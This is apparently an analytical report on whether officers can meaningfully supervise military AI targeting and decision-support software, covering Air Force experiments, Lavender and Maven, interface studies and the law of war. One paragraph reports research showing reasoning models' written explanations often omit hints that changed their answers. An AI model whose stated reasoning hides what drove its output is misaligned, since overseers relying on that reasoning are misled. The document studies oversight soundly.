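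How well this works depends on how many of the top-ranked options are valid, and it isn't clear whether the 70 percent refers to the top-ranked options or to all the options. If it refers to the top-ranked ones, an officer who always took the first option would choose an invalid plan for about six of the 20 problems.

Many of the options may also differ only slightly. Ten aircraft, six weapons and five routes make 300 combinations. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the experiments, gave a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for cloudy weather as an example of a bad match. If two of the six weapons in the invented case use infrared, cloud makes 100 of the 300 options invalid and leaves 67 percent valid. Reading all 300 would take two and a half hours, but an officer who asks whether the software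 took the weather into account could find those 100 in under a minute.

People can probably supervise thousands of options by checking the assumptions that many of them share. To do so, an officer has to know what the software considered and what it didn't.

Claude also described the results more cautiously than the official announcement did. The software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, not all of them "completely viable", while the crews took 16 minutes to produce three. The announcement said the software produced 30 times as many options as the crews, not about three times as many, so the two figures probably count different things. It also said the software was about as accurate as the crews. Both descriptions could be right if the crews' plans also had flaws.

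### Who decided which plans were viable?

DASH 3 gave American, Canadian and British crews a harder task. They had to work out longer plans, such as how to get a bomber to its target with refuelling, surveillance and electronic support. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force news release from January 2026, 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

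Henley does not say who judged the plans, by what standard, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. If the judges checked plans against fixed rules for fuel, timing and distance, a program built around the same rules would do very well, and a crew with an otherwise clever plan would fail because of one arithmetic mistake. If experienced officers judged the plans without knowing their source, the result would be much more impressive.

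The comparison is also between the best software and human performance in general. Seven teams took part, and the best crew may have done much better than 48 percent. The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused the mismatch that Claude described. Organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

Even a generous reading of the result creates a problem for supervision. The Air Force says that people will make the final decision, so officers whose own plans pass about half the time would review plans that pass 97 times in 100. It isn't clear that they could pick out the three bad plans, even though judging a plan is easier than making one. A reviewer who catches half of the bad plans and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones would reject about 11 plans in 100, about ten of them good.

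An air force could respond by dropping the review, or by asking reviewers to look only for information the software can't have, such as news of a ceasefire that began an hour ago. The second option uses people's time better. It also still gives an officer a reason to refuse a plan, even if the machine is the better planner.

Operators in DASH 3 grew more confident in the tools as they used them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. Using a draft this way is sensible when there is time to improve it. Whether her growing trust was justified depends on how often she and her colleagues noticed what the plans were missing, which can't be determined from how fast they worked.

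The Air Force has continued the experiments in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) again reported faster decisions. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reported that workload data from a more recent test supported the finding that Air Force and Space Force crews face the same decision-making challenges. An audit with planted errors, like the one described earlier, would show how many invalid plans the crews approve.

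### A filter that dims two targets in five

Few experiments have examined whether a filter helps a busy operator even when it hides things that matter. Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) tested this with six employees of the defence company Saab in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*. Five had military experience with command-and-control systems, and the sixth was an engineer who knew the systems well.

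The participants looked at a map with 150 targets. Every ten seconds, black rings appeared around five of them, and the participants had to click on all five. A round lasted a minute, so the highest possible score was 30. In half of these rounds, a filter enlarged three of the five ringed targets and dimmed the other two along with the rest of the map. Hallenberg and Palmgren had chosen in advance what the filter would highlight, so it contained no real AI.

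To raise the workload, the participants also had to listen to a series of letters and notice when one repeated. In the easier version, they compared each letter with the one just before it, and in the harder version, with the one two places back.

| Extra workload | Better with the filter | Better without it | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Easier letter task | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Harder letter task | 4 | 1 | 1 |

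Hallenberg and Palmgren conclude that an adaptive filter helps under high workload, but their result supports this only weakly. If the filter made no difference, it would still come out ahead by chance in four or more of five untied comparisons about 19 percent of the time.

The participants' misses are more informative than who won. With the filter on, they clicked nearly every highlighted target, and in the rounds with a letter task they missed none. But they found the dimmed targets harder to spot than the same kind of ringed target on an unfiltered map. A total score can hide this tradeoff. For example, with the filter off, someone might find 12 of the 18 targets that the filter highlights and 8 of the 12 others, for a total of 20. With it on, the same person might find all 18 but only 4 of the others, for a total of 22. In this example, whose scores are invented, the filter raises the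 total but doubles the misses among the targets it dims.

That is a good exchange if the filter has picked the most important targets, but the higher score is worth very little if the filter has dimmed a missile launcher and enlarged three supply trucks. The thesis could not test this, because all the ringed targets counted equally and Hallenberg and Palmgren told participants what information the AI used for its choices so that they wouldn't doubt it.

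With no extra task, all six participants felt at least as much in control without the filter as with it. With the harder letter task, the filter clearly gave a greater sense of control. An overloaded operator may therefore welcome a filter just when she is least able to look for what it has dimmed. The dimmed targets were still on the map, so a participant with a few seconds to spare could find them, which would not be possible if the software removed them altogether.

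### Twenty seconds for a name

The best-known report of rushed review comes from Israel's war in Gaza, where Israeli intelligence used two systems that are often confused. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli armed forces, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that an AI-based targeting system had generated 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021. Before that, he said, intelligence staff had produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. The army has described the aim of its Gospel system as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match would be a sign of excellent software only if the person had worked independently, because the two would also match if the person had stopped disagreeing with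 the machine.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". These short reviews were of suspected junior militants, mainly in the first weeks of the war. Officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, since Hamas's armed wing has no women.

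That check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but it would miss a man who shared a militant's name or a male rescue worker whose calling pattern resembled a fighter's. The officers said the system made these kinds of mistakes.

Reviewing each of the roughly 37,000 people on the reported list for twenty seconds would take about 206 hours. At twenty minutes each, the review would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in under a month. An organisation of that size could therefore have done a longer review, but only if commanders had accepted a much slower start to the bombing. The officers said their superiors were pressing for more targets.

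The army rejected the report and said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

The first part of this denial is hard to accept. Abraham cites a 2023 lecture in which the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described software that looks for people who resemble known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. The second part may well describe the rules accurately. But the officers were describing what they did, and a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show how long the examinations took.

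Later reporting is consistent with the officers' account but doesn't confirm the 20-second figure. In December 2024, The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that the army used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and then turned to an unproven AI-based system to find new ones. The Washington Post reported that month that soldiers sometimes relied on Lavender's predictions with less corroboration than prewar rules required. The Guardian also published the 20-second figure, but its article drew on the same six officers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

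Very short reviews are also consistent with the explanation Kahn and her colleagues prefer, that commanders chose how much certainty to accept. The officers said that the army began to rely on Lavender's list after staff checked a sample and found it about 90 percent accurate. If commanders had already decided that 90 percent was good enough, the officer at the screen had little left to decide.

Some officers therefore probably approved some targets in about 20 seconds early in the war, but nobody outside the army knows how common this was. The army could settle the question with its computer logs, if these show when an officer opened each entry and when she approved it. The logs would also have to show which records she looked at, because an officer can spend 20 minutes on a file that contains only the data behind Lavender's score.

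## Do explanations and interface design restore understanding?

More time for review helps only if the officer has something to examine. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the warning. According to *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019), he decided this because an attack with only five missiles seemed illogical, the system was new, the message had passed its verification steps suspiciously fast, and ground radars didn't corroborate it.

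Petrov was right, and most of his reasons came from information the alarm didn't provide. He knew something about the system and how a real attack would look, and he knew what a different sensor showed. Designers of military software hope to put similar information on the operator's screen.

### What a screen can show

Interfaces can show five kinds of information about an entry on a list, and each closes a different gap. In the case of the truck at the farm, they would work like this:

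| What the screen shows | What the operator could learn | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Whether the image, signal or report really supports the label | Whether there are other vehicles that the software missed |
| The software's reasons | Which features led to the label "launcher" | Whether those features are good evidence of a launcher |
| Its confidence | Which entries to check first | Whether the score still holds in snow or in a new district |
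| The age of the information | Whether the truck may have left | Whether the original record was right |
| Rejected alternatives | Which objects fell just below the cut-off, and which plans the software dropped | What no sensor saw and no program proposed |

Source data and dates mainly help an operator understand the situation. Reasons and rejected alternatives can help her understand the options and the filter. Confidence scores are useful only if someone has compared them with results. If a detector scores a hundred objects at 0.9, about ninety should be what it labelled them. Many detectors' raw scores don't meet this standard, and a score that was accurate in a busy district can be far too high in a quiet one.

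Showing everything at once would bring back the overload that filters are meant to relieve, so designers usually show a summary and let the operator click for details. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, propose a display of this kind for fighter pilots who direct several drones. Each plan gets an overall success rate, with bars below it for how well the plan meets the objectives and how risky it is. Small grey icons turn yellow or red when something is wrong. If a new missile battery spoils the current plan, the pilot sees the alternatives side by side and can click for details.

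In their example, a plan that meets 60 percent of its objectives at a risk level of 80 percent gets an overall rate of 40 percent. A more cautious plan that achieves less could get the same rate, so the two lower bars matter more than the overall rate to a pilot choosing between the plans. The grey icons are also ambiguous, because an icon would look the same whether the route is clear or nobody has searched it.

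In simulations, airline and drone pilots accurately picked out abnormal states using earlier displays with the same colour scheme. Fighter pilots helped develop the new display but had not yet evaluated it.

### Eight hundred dots or four icons

A summary can help a supervisor understand a swarm better than a view of every drone. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two displays for supervising four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group had to find the best of several targets in a city and move to it. The drones chose a target by a kind of vote, and the supervisor could add support for a target, tell a group to abandon one, or order a decision.

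One display showed all 800 drones as moving dots. The other showed each group as a single icon, where each area stood for a state and was brighter when more of the group's drones were in that state. Twenty-eight people used each display and answered questions about the swarm while they worked.

| | Individual drones | One icon per group |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the swarm answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
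| Best target chosen | 75% | 88% |
| Best target chosen, hard decisions only | 66% | 81% |
| Average time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

Without a supervisor, the drones chose the best target about 74 percent of the time. Supervisors who could see every drone were faster than the unsupervised swarm but hardly more accurate, while those who saw the icons improved the swarm's choices considerably.

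The comparison has a serious flaw, because the two sets of participants were at different universities and used different software and monitors, which may explain some of the gap. The icons also weren't enough by themselves. Two-thirds of the questions depended on numbers in pop-up windows, and participants with the icon display kept more of these windows open. They also more often told a group to abandon the best available target.

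One proposed improvement would make the display clearer but less accurate. When a group moved, a few drones sometimes got lost and kept visiting a target that the supervisor had told the group to abandon. The screen still showed some support for that target, and some supervisors repeated the order needlessly. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the display could show zero support as soon as the supervisor gives the order. That would stop the repeated orders, but it would also hide the drones that never received the first one, which are the drones a commander most needs to see if they are armed.

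### A second look on request

An operator who sees a summary of what the software concluded still needs the evidence to check it. *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) tested the value of better evidence with 120 people recruited online. A simulated drone swarm searched a park and sent back blurry pictures of possible casualties, some of which were trees, animals or other decoys. Half of the participants had only these pictures, while the other half could send a drone back for a sharper one, which took time.

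| | Blurry pictures only | Sharper pictures on request |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures judged | 720 | 656 |
| Judged correctly | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Real casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |
| Workload, self-rated | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Trust in the swarm, self-rated | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The group with sharper pictures judged fewer cases but got more of them right, and it dismissed far fewer real casualties. The sharper pictures served the same purpose as a second drone pass over the farm, so the result supports the view that operators need a way to get new evidence.

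Participants asked for a sharper picture in 311 of the 656 cases. They were right in 88 percent of those cases and 86 percent of the others, so they probably asked mainly when the blurry picture was hard to read. If so, people can use a limited number of extra checks sensibly, and an army would not have to recheck everything.

Abioye and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two groups performed about equally well. Their overall score weighted speed twice as heavily as accuracy, which suits a search where people can die because of an hour's delay. A headquarters that scored its target reviews the same way would see little reason to spend time on the second look.

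Trust in the swarm also rose, although the swarm was no better at telling casualties from decoys. People may reasonably have trusted it more because it could fetch a useful picture. But the same effect in a targeting system could lead officers to trust its labels more because its images are sharper.

### When a drone explains itself

Unlike an image, an explanation is supposed to show why the software acted. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied explanations for people who supervise search-and-rescue drones. When a drone changed its behaviour, a message appeared on the map, saying, for example, that it had detected mist and would fly lower and slower.

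In a first trial with 26 students, 83 percent could not understand or verify everything when several events happened at once. The researchers then shortened the messages and kept detailed ones for when the drone's confidence was low. They showed the new version to 78 crowd workers, who each watched one of five videos, and to seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. Some videos contained planted mistakes.

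In two videos, one drone correctly reported a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. With short messages, 64 percent of the crowd workers knew about both reports and what the drones had done in response, compared with 48 percent with detailed messages. This suggests that longer explanations can reduce understanding, but an average of only 16 people watched each video, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

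The measure is also less demanding than it sounds, because someone who knew that a drone had reported mist and slowed down counted as aware of the event, even though there was no mist. Only two of the seven experienced viewers noticed the false report in the version with short messages.

The clearest failure came when a drone in one video mistook an object for a person and started to follow it. Five of the seven experienced viewers believed a person was there. The crowd workers answered 23 percent of the questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5 percent for a video in which the drone was right. About four in five of them had looked at the drone's video or wanted to, but many complained that they couldn't make out the objects in it.

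Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't show that, because it had no comparison group without explanations. It does show that people who receive an explanation still need evidence clear enough to contradict it.

Their rule for when to show details works well when the software has good reason to be uncertain, since the operator then sees more about the doubtful cases. But when the drone is confident and wrong, as in the video with the false mist and short messages, she sees the least information about the case in which she needs it most.

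### Reasons that persuade without informing

Better evidence on explanations comes from experiments outside the military that compared people who were given explanations with people who weren't. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. The explanations did make people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

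The main difficulty with explanations is that if they make every recommendation more convincing, an officer can feel better informed while approving more bad targets along with the good ones. In *Black Box Warfare*, soldiers approved explained recommendations at higher rates, but that result can't rule out this problem.

Explanations do help under some conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. A path drawn through a maze is easy to check because people can see where it crosses a wall.

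An explanation such as "This record rests on an image from 2013" gives an officer something she can check against a newer image, while "The object matches the profile of a launcher" only repeats the label. People also sometimes repeat an assumption when they are asked to check it. Before US forces struck the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, someone in the aircraft asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. According to Kovite, the man on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile.

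Kovite argues that explainable machines could be easier to correct than people, who often don't know their own reasons. She cites an experiment in which people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They said they chose it because of the box or because their mother used it, and none mentioned the words.

She wrote in 2019, before officers started using language models to explain military intelligence, and these models have a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Newer models have replaced both, but an officer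 still can't assume that a fluent explanation of why a target is on the list gives the real reason. The officer can check whether the records it cites exist and support the conclusion, which is a good reason to design explanations around records.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments across many tasks and found no clear benefit, on average, from adding explanations or confidence scores. People working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. An average over such different tasks is weak evidence about any particular screen, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an explanation will restore an officer's control.

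### Tested reliability instead of insight

If explanations often fail to help, perhaps operators need to know only how well the system works. The philosopher Alex John London argues this about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. On this view, an army should spend its money on testing the detector carefully rather than on explaining how it works.

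The argument is strong, though limited. An officer who learns that the detector finds 95 percent of launchers in the open but only 20 percent of those under tarpaulins can use that immediately, while a diagram of the model's layers would not help her assess the farm.

A tested accuracy figure holds only in conditions like those of the test. Maven's accuracy was roughly 60 percent overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Military Times. An officer who relied on the overall figure in fog would expect about 60 correct labels in 100 and get fewer than 30. Analysts probably do worse in fog too, but they can see that visibility is poor.

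An experiment with pilots suggests a way to combine the two approaches. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave thirty flight instructors a simulated aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was quicker to reverse a response that wasn't working.

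For a target list, this would mean showing the test result for the current conditions, such as that the detector found 20 percent of covered vehicles in light snow. If nobody has tested the detector in snow, the screen should show that instead of the general average. Enemies make this harder because they can create untested conditions. Once a brigade learns that tarpaulins hide its vehicles from the detector, it will buy more of them, and last year's average will overstate how many vehicles the detector finds. Somebody then has to understand the model well enough to suspect why it is failing. That can be an engineer, as long as the officer can quickly report that something looks wrong.

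### Making people decide first

Some designers change the order of the work instead of adding information. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose ingredients to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately got the advice and an explanation. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, so an army that chose its software by user satisfaction might choose a less protective one.

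Deciding before seeing an algorithm's answer doesn't keep people from deferring to it when they have little evidence of their own. Participants in Holbrook's drone experiment also answered before they heard the robot's opinion, and still deferred to it in most disagreements. The method works best when operators also have source data they can read.

It is also hard to apply to a target list, because an object's presence on the list reveals the software's answer. Staff could remove the labels, mix the 386 flagged objects with some that the detector did not flag, and ask an officer to identify each one. At two minutes each, the flagged objects alone would take almost 13 hours. A headquarters without that much time could use the method only near homes, schools and hospitals, if its maps of these are up to date.

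### What training can add

Roundtree and colleagues note that most studies of swarm displays trained people only to use the controls and didn't compare training methods. The evidence from process control is better. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its advice. The training reduced complacency but didn't remove it, and some people still followed a wrong diagnosis.

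An army could do the same by letting officers see the detector miss a covered launcher and count two trucks as one during exercises, where its mistakes harm nobody. The soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises learned about the weather problem in much the same way.

This is difficult with so many users. Maven has more than 100,000 by Harper's figure, so a single day of such training for all of them would take at least 5,000 classes of 20 people. Much of what they learn may also go out of date when the Pentagon replaces a model, as it did with Anthropic's in 2026. Most users don't approve targets, though, so an army could start with the few who do and repeat their training after each major update.

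### What changed in Maven after Minab

In response to the strike on the school, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near targets, and Central Command has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

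A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the re-check looks for disqualifying facts about a target that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it has already caught some anomalies. Those catches are encouraging, but they don't show how many errors the re-check missed.

The change partly reverses the old order of work. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers who noticed something odd about a target would send it to computer vision for a closer look. Under that practice, the school would get a closer look only if something about it first seemed odd to a reviewer. The new functions are an improvement because they can examine targets that no one suspects.

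Software that flags inconsistencies in target information is another filter. Its threshold for an "inconsistency" determines which targets a person looks at again, and a target can go unflagged for different reasons. Suppose the software finds useful public information about 700 of 1,000 sites and nothing about the other 300, many of them in villages. If the screen shows only a flag or no flag, a village school with no website looks just as safe to strike as a barracks that the software has confirmed from three sources. Operators would need to see at least three results: checked and consistent, checked and doubtful, and not enough information to check.

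Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases, The Yeshiva World reports. A wrong record can therefore reappear each time staff build a new list. If the re-check catches it nine times in ten, and each check is independent, the chance of missing it at least once in five lists is about 41 percent. A person who corrected the record before the first list would remove that risk from all five. Before the strike, some staff believed that Maven would flag stale data. It now does so in some cases, which gives them more reason to believe this and makes it more important that they know which cases it doesn't cover.

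### A test with planted errors

An audit with planted errors can also show whether a new display, explanation or course improves detection. Suppose testers put 60 faulty target files among 600, and operators reject 45 of the 60. The detection rate is 75 percent, but because the sample is fairly small, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 63 to 84 percent.

The other 540 files, which are sound, matter just as much, because operators could also reach 75 percent by rejecting three files in four at random. If they rejected only 54 of the 540, or 10 percent, they could tell the two kinds apart.

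An average of 75 percent can hide a serious weakness. If the 60 faults consist of 20 wrong labels, 20 outdated records and 20 bad merges, the operators could reach that average by catching 19, 19 and 7 of them, missing most of the bad merges. With only 20 bad merges in the test, the true detection rate for them could be anywhere from about 18 to 57 percent, so the testers would know there is a problem but not how serious it is.

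Comparing two interfaces requires a much larger test. If operators catch 70 percent of faults with the old screen and 80 percent with the new one, testers need about 290 faulty files for each screen to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If one file in ten is faulty, that means nearly 6,000 files across both screens. Most display studies in this field are far too small to detect an improvement of this size.

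Even a large test would probably overestimate how well operators spot faulty files. One file in ten is faulty in the example, and people find rare errors harder to spot than common ones. If only 2 percent of real files are faulty, testers would need 3,000 files to include 60 faulty ones at that rate. Operators who know they are taking a test may also look more carefully than they would several nights into a war.

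Testers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. For each planted fault, they should also record whether the operators could have found evidence of it. If a file wrongly lists a school as a barracks and every record the operators can open repeats the error, nobody will catch it, even with training on automation bias.

Most importantly, all 60 faults are in files that the operators see, so even a perfect score would give no information about what the filter left out. To learn that, the army has to sample rejected objects or hide real ones in the field. It can also test whether officers understand the filter by showing them 40 new scenes and asking which objects the detector will box. If the detector boxes the target in 20 scenes and misses it in the other 20, an officer who assumes that it finds everything will get only half of them right. An officer who has learned how snow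 and tarpaulins affect the scores should do much better, though the next update could make that knowledge out of date.

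## What law and policy require operators to understand

The law of war requires attackers to check their targets, spare civilians where they can and weigh the harm they expect to cause. How well officers can do these things depends on what they know, but the law doesn't mention algorithmic filters, and no treaty requires an army to test whether its officers can predict what a detector will mark. Governments have added policies and political commitments, though most of these cover weapons rather than the software that produces target lists.

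### Control or judgement?

Article 36, a small British campaign group named after a treaty article on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. The British government had promised that people would always control its weapons, and the group wanted that promise to cover each individual attack. It later argued that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, has no real control. In a 2016 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it listed what control requires:

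- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings
- timely human judgement and a chance to intervene
- accountability

An officer with accurate information about the technology would know that tarpaulins lower a detector's scores, so this definition covers understanding the filter as well as the situation.

The United States has used a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", since the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American officials defended the phrase with an example very close to Article 36's. They wrote that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if she reflexively approved whatever strikes it recommended.

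Both sides therefore reject human approval as a mere formality, but disagree about whether every attack needs a minimum of human control. "Appropriate" can mean less human involvement when a ship defends itself against missiles than when an aircraft attacks a city, and American officials value that flexibility. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. "Meaningful" has no agreed definition either, though it rules out involvement that makes no difference.

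The Cove compares the wording that several governments use:

| Who | Wording |
|---|---|
| 42 states at the UN talks, September 2025 | "Meaningful human control" |
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| United Kingdom, 2024 rules on military AI | "Appropriate human oversight", although wider British policy also uses "meaningful human control" |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |

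The British and NATO wording applies to military AI in general, so it also covers decision support. But none of these phrases specifies what an operator must know. No treaty in force uses any of them as a test, so a court judging an attack would use older rules.

### Verifying a target

Most of those rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its main rules on attacks apply to them as customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as binding.

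People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of AI decision support systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For the truck at the farm, legal qualification means deciding that missile launchers are lawful targets, which is easy. Classification means deciding that this truck is a launcher. Identification and location mean establishing that it is the same truck and is still there.

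An officer can check the truck's location with a new drone pass, and its classification if the image is clear enough. Legal qualification is harder to check when the software rates people, because the officer may see only a name and a score. Whoever chose which patterns of calls and contacts count as signs of membership in an armed group has partly decided who is a lawful target.

A yellow box isn't enough by itself to verify a target if only 49 percent of boxes mark real ones. The law sets no percentage that would be enough. If attackers are in doubt about whether a building such as a home or school is being used for military purposes, the Protocol requires them to presume that it isn't. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023, but it doesn't apply when the available information indicates a military target. The presumption therefore protects civilians only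 if somebody has a doubt, and officials reportedly remained confident that the school in Minab was a military building.

Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* argues for a much stricter test, under which an approval falls short of the law unless the officer fully understands how the software reached its recommendation. This goes too far, since officers have long relied on radar without understanding every circuit. The article also quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability". He wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process, but didn't need to know what every "neuron" was doing. His standard is more useful for verification, provided the officer can trace an entry back to records she can check.

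Spending twenty minutes on each target may be feasible for ten targets but impossible for a thousand on the same morning. If feasibility depended only on the time left for each target, commanders could weaken the duty by choosing to attack more of them. The better reading is that a commander who chooses when to start a campaign must treat a shorter list as a feasible option, though an army under missile fire has fewer choices.

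### Precautions that depend on seeing the alternatives

Attackers must also choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians when circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. The last operator can call off an attack for that reason only if she knows which facts the approval was based on.

Under a less familiar rule, when several targets would bring a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one they expect to endanger civilians least. Suppose destroying either of two bridges would stop the same convoy, but one is next to a market. If the software ranks bridges by strategic importance and cuts off the list just above the safer one, an officer may break the rule without knowing she had a choice. To follow the rule reliably, she needs to know whether the software searched for safer alternatives and whether the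 cut-off removed any.

### Weighing civilian harm

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a verified military target, if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule sets no fixed ratio for weighing civilian lives against military gains such as destroying a launcher.

Software can supply a figure for expected harm, but an officer has to know what it includes. Suppose a drone watched a farm with a launcher on it for two hours and saw two people, and the screen shows "expected civilian casualties: 2". If six people live there and four were indoors, an officer who takes the figure as a full count will weigh destroying the launcher against harm to only two of the six people at risk. She needs to know how long the drone watched and whether the estimate includes people it couldn't see.

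Uncertainty about the target lowers the expected military advantage. If the truck has only an even chance of being a launcher, the expected advantage is half of what it would be for a certain launcher, but the family in the house is in just as much danger. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* argues that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. If another drone pass could settle what the truck is, the officer should order it first rather than simply halve the advantage and go ahead.

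*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) examines how AI affects rules with relatively indeterminate terms. Its two main claims are that AI makes the law of targeting more mechanical and more objective. A fixed limit on expected deaths would be easier to apply consistently than the word "excessive". But if the software removes every strike above the limit and passes every strike below it, the person who set the limit has made much of the legal judgement in advance, without knowing anything about the particular target.

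### What a reasonable commander would have known

Courts don't judge commanders with hindsight. The German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because it judged his decision by the situation as it appeared to him at the time. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out a more demanding test for proportionality. Under this "reasonable commander" standard, the question is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

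A filter affects what information is available. If a summary leaves out the neighbour's view that the truck belongs to a grain dealer, but the commander could open the full report with one click, a court could fairly treat that view as available to her. An image that the software stored but ranked below the cut-off is a harder case, especially if she had no practical way to search for it. If there was no sensor to take an image, she can't use one, but she can be expected to know that there was no sensor.

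The NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how far the standard can excuse people who receive bad data. In 2000 a committee that reviewed the bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to charge senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. By this reasoning, nobody could be criminally responsible when a mistake starts in a database and several honest reviewers miss it.

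The same committee wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and that failures in a small number of cases don't necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. For a filter, this means that commanders have to know how it performs in current conditions. A commander who relies on a well-tested detector has a good defence if it makes a rare mistake, but a much weaker one if she keeps using it in snow after her analysts report that it no longer works there.

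What counts as reasonable should also change with training. An officer in 2017 might have believed in good faith that "98 percent accurate" meant that 98 of every 100 boxes were right. Once armies teach officers what such figures leave out, that mistake becomes harder to excuse.

### The UN finding on Minab

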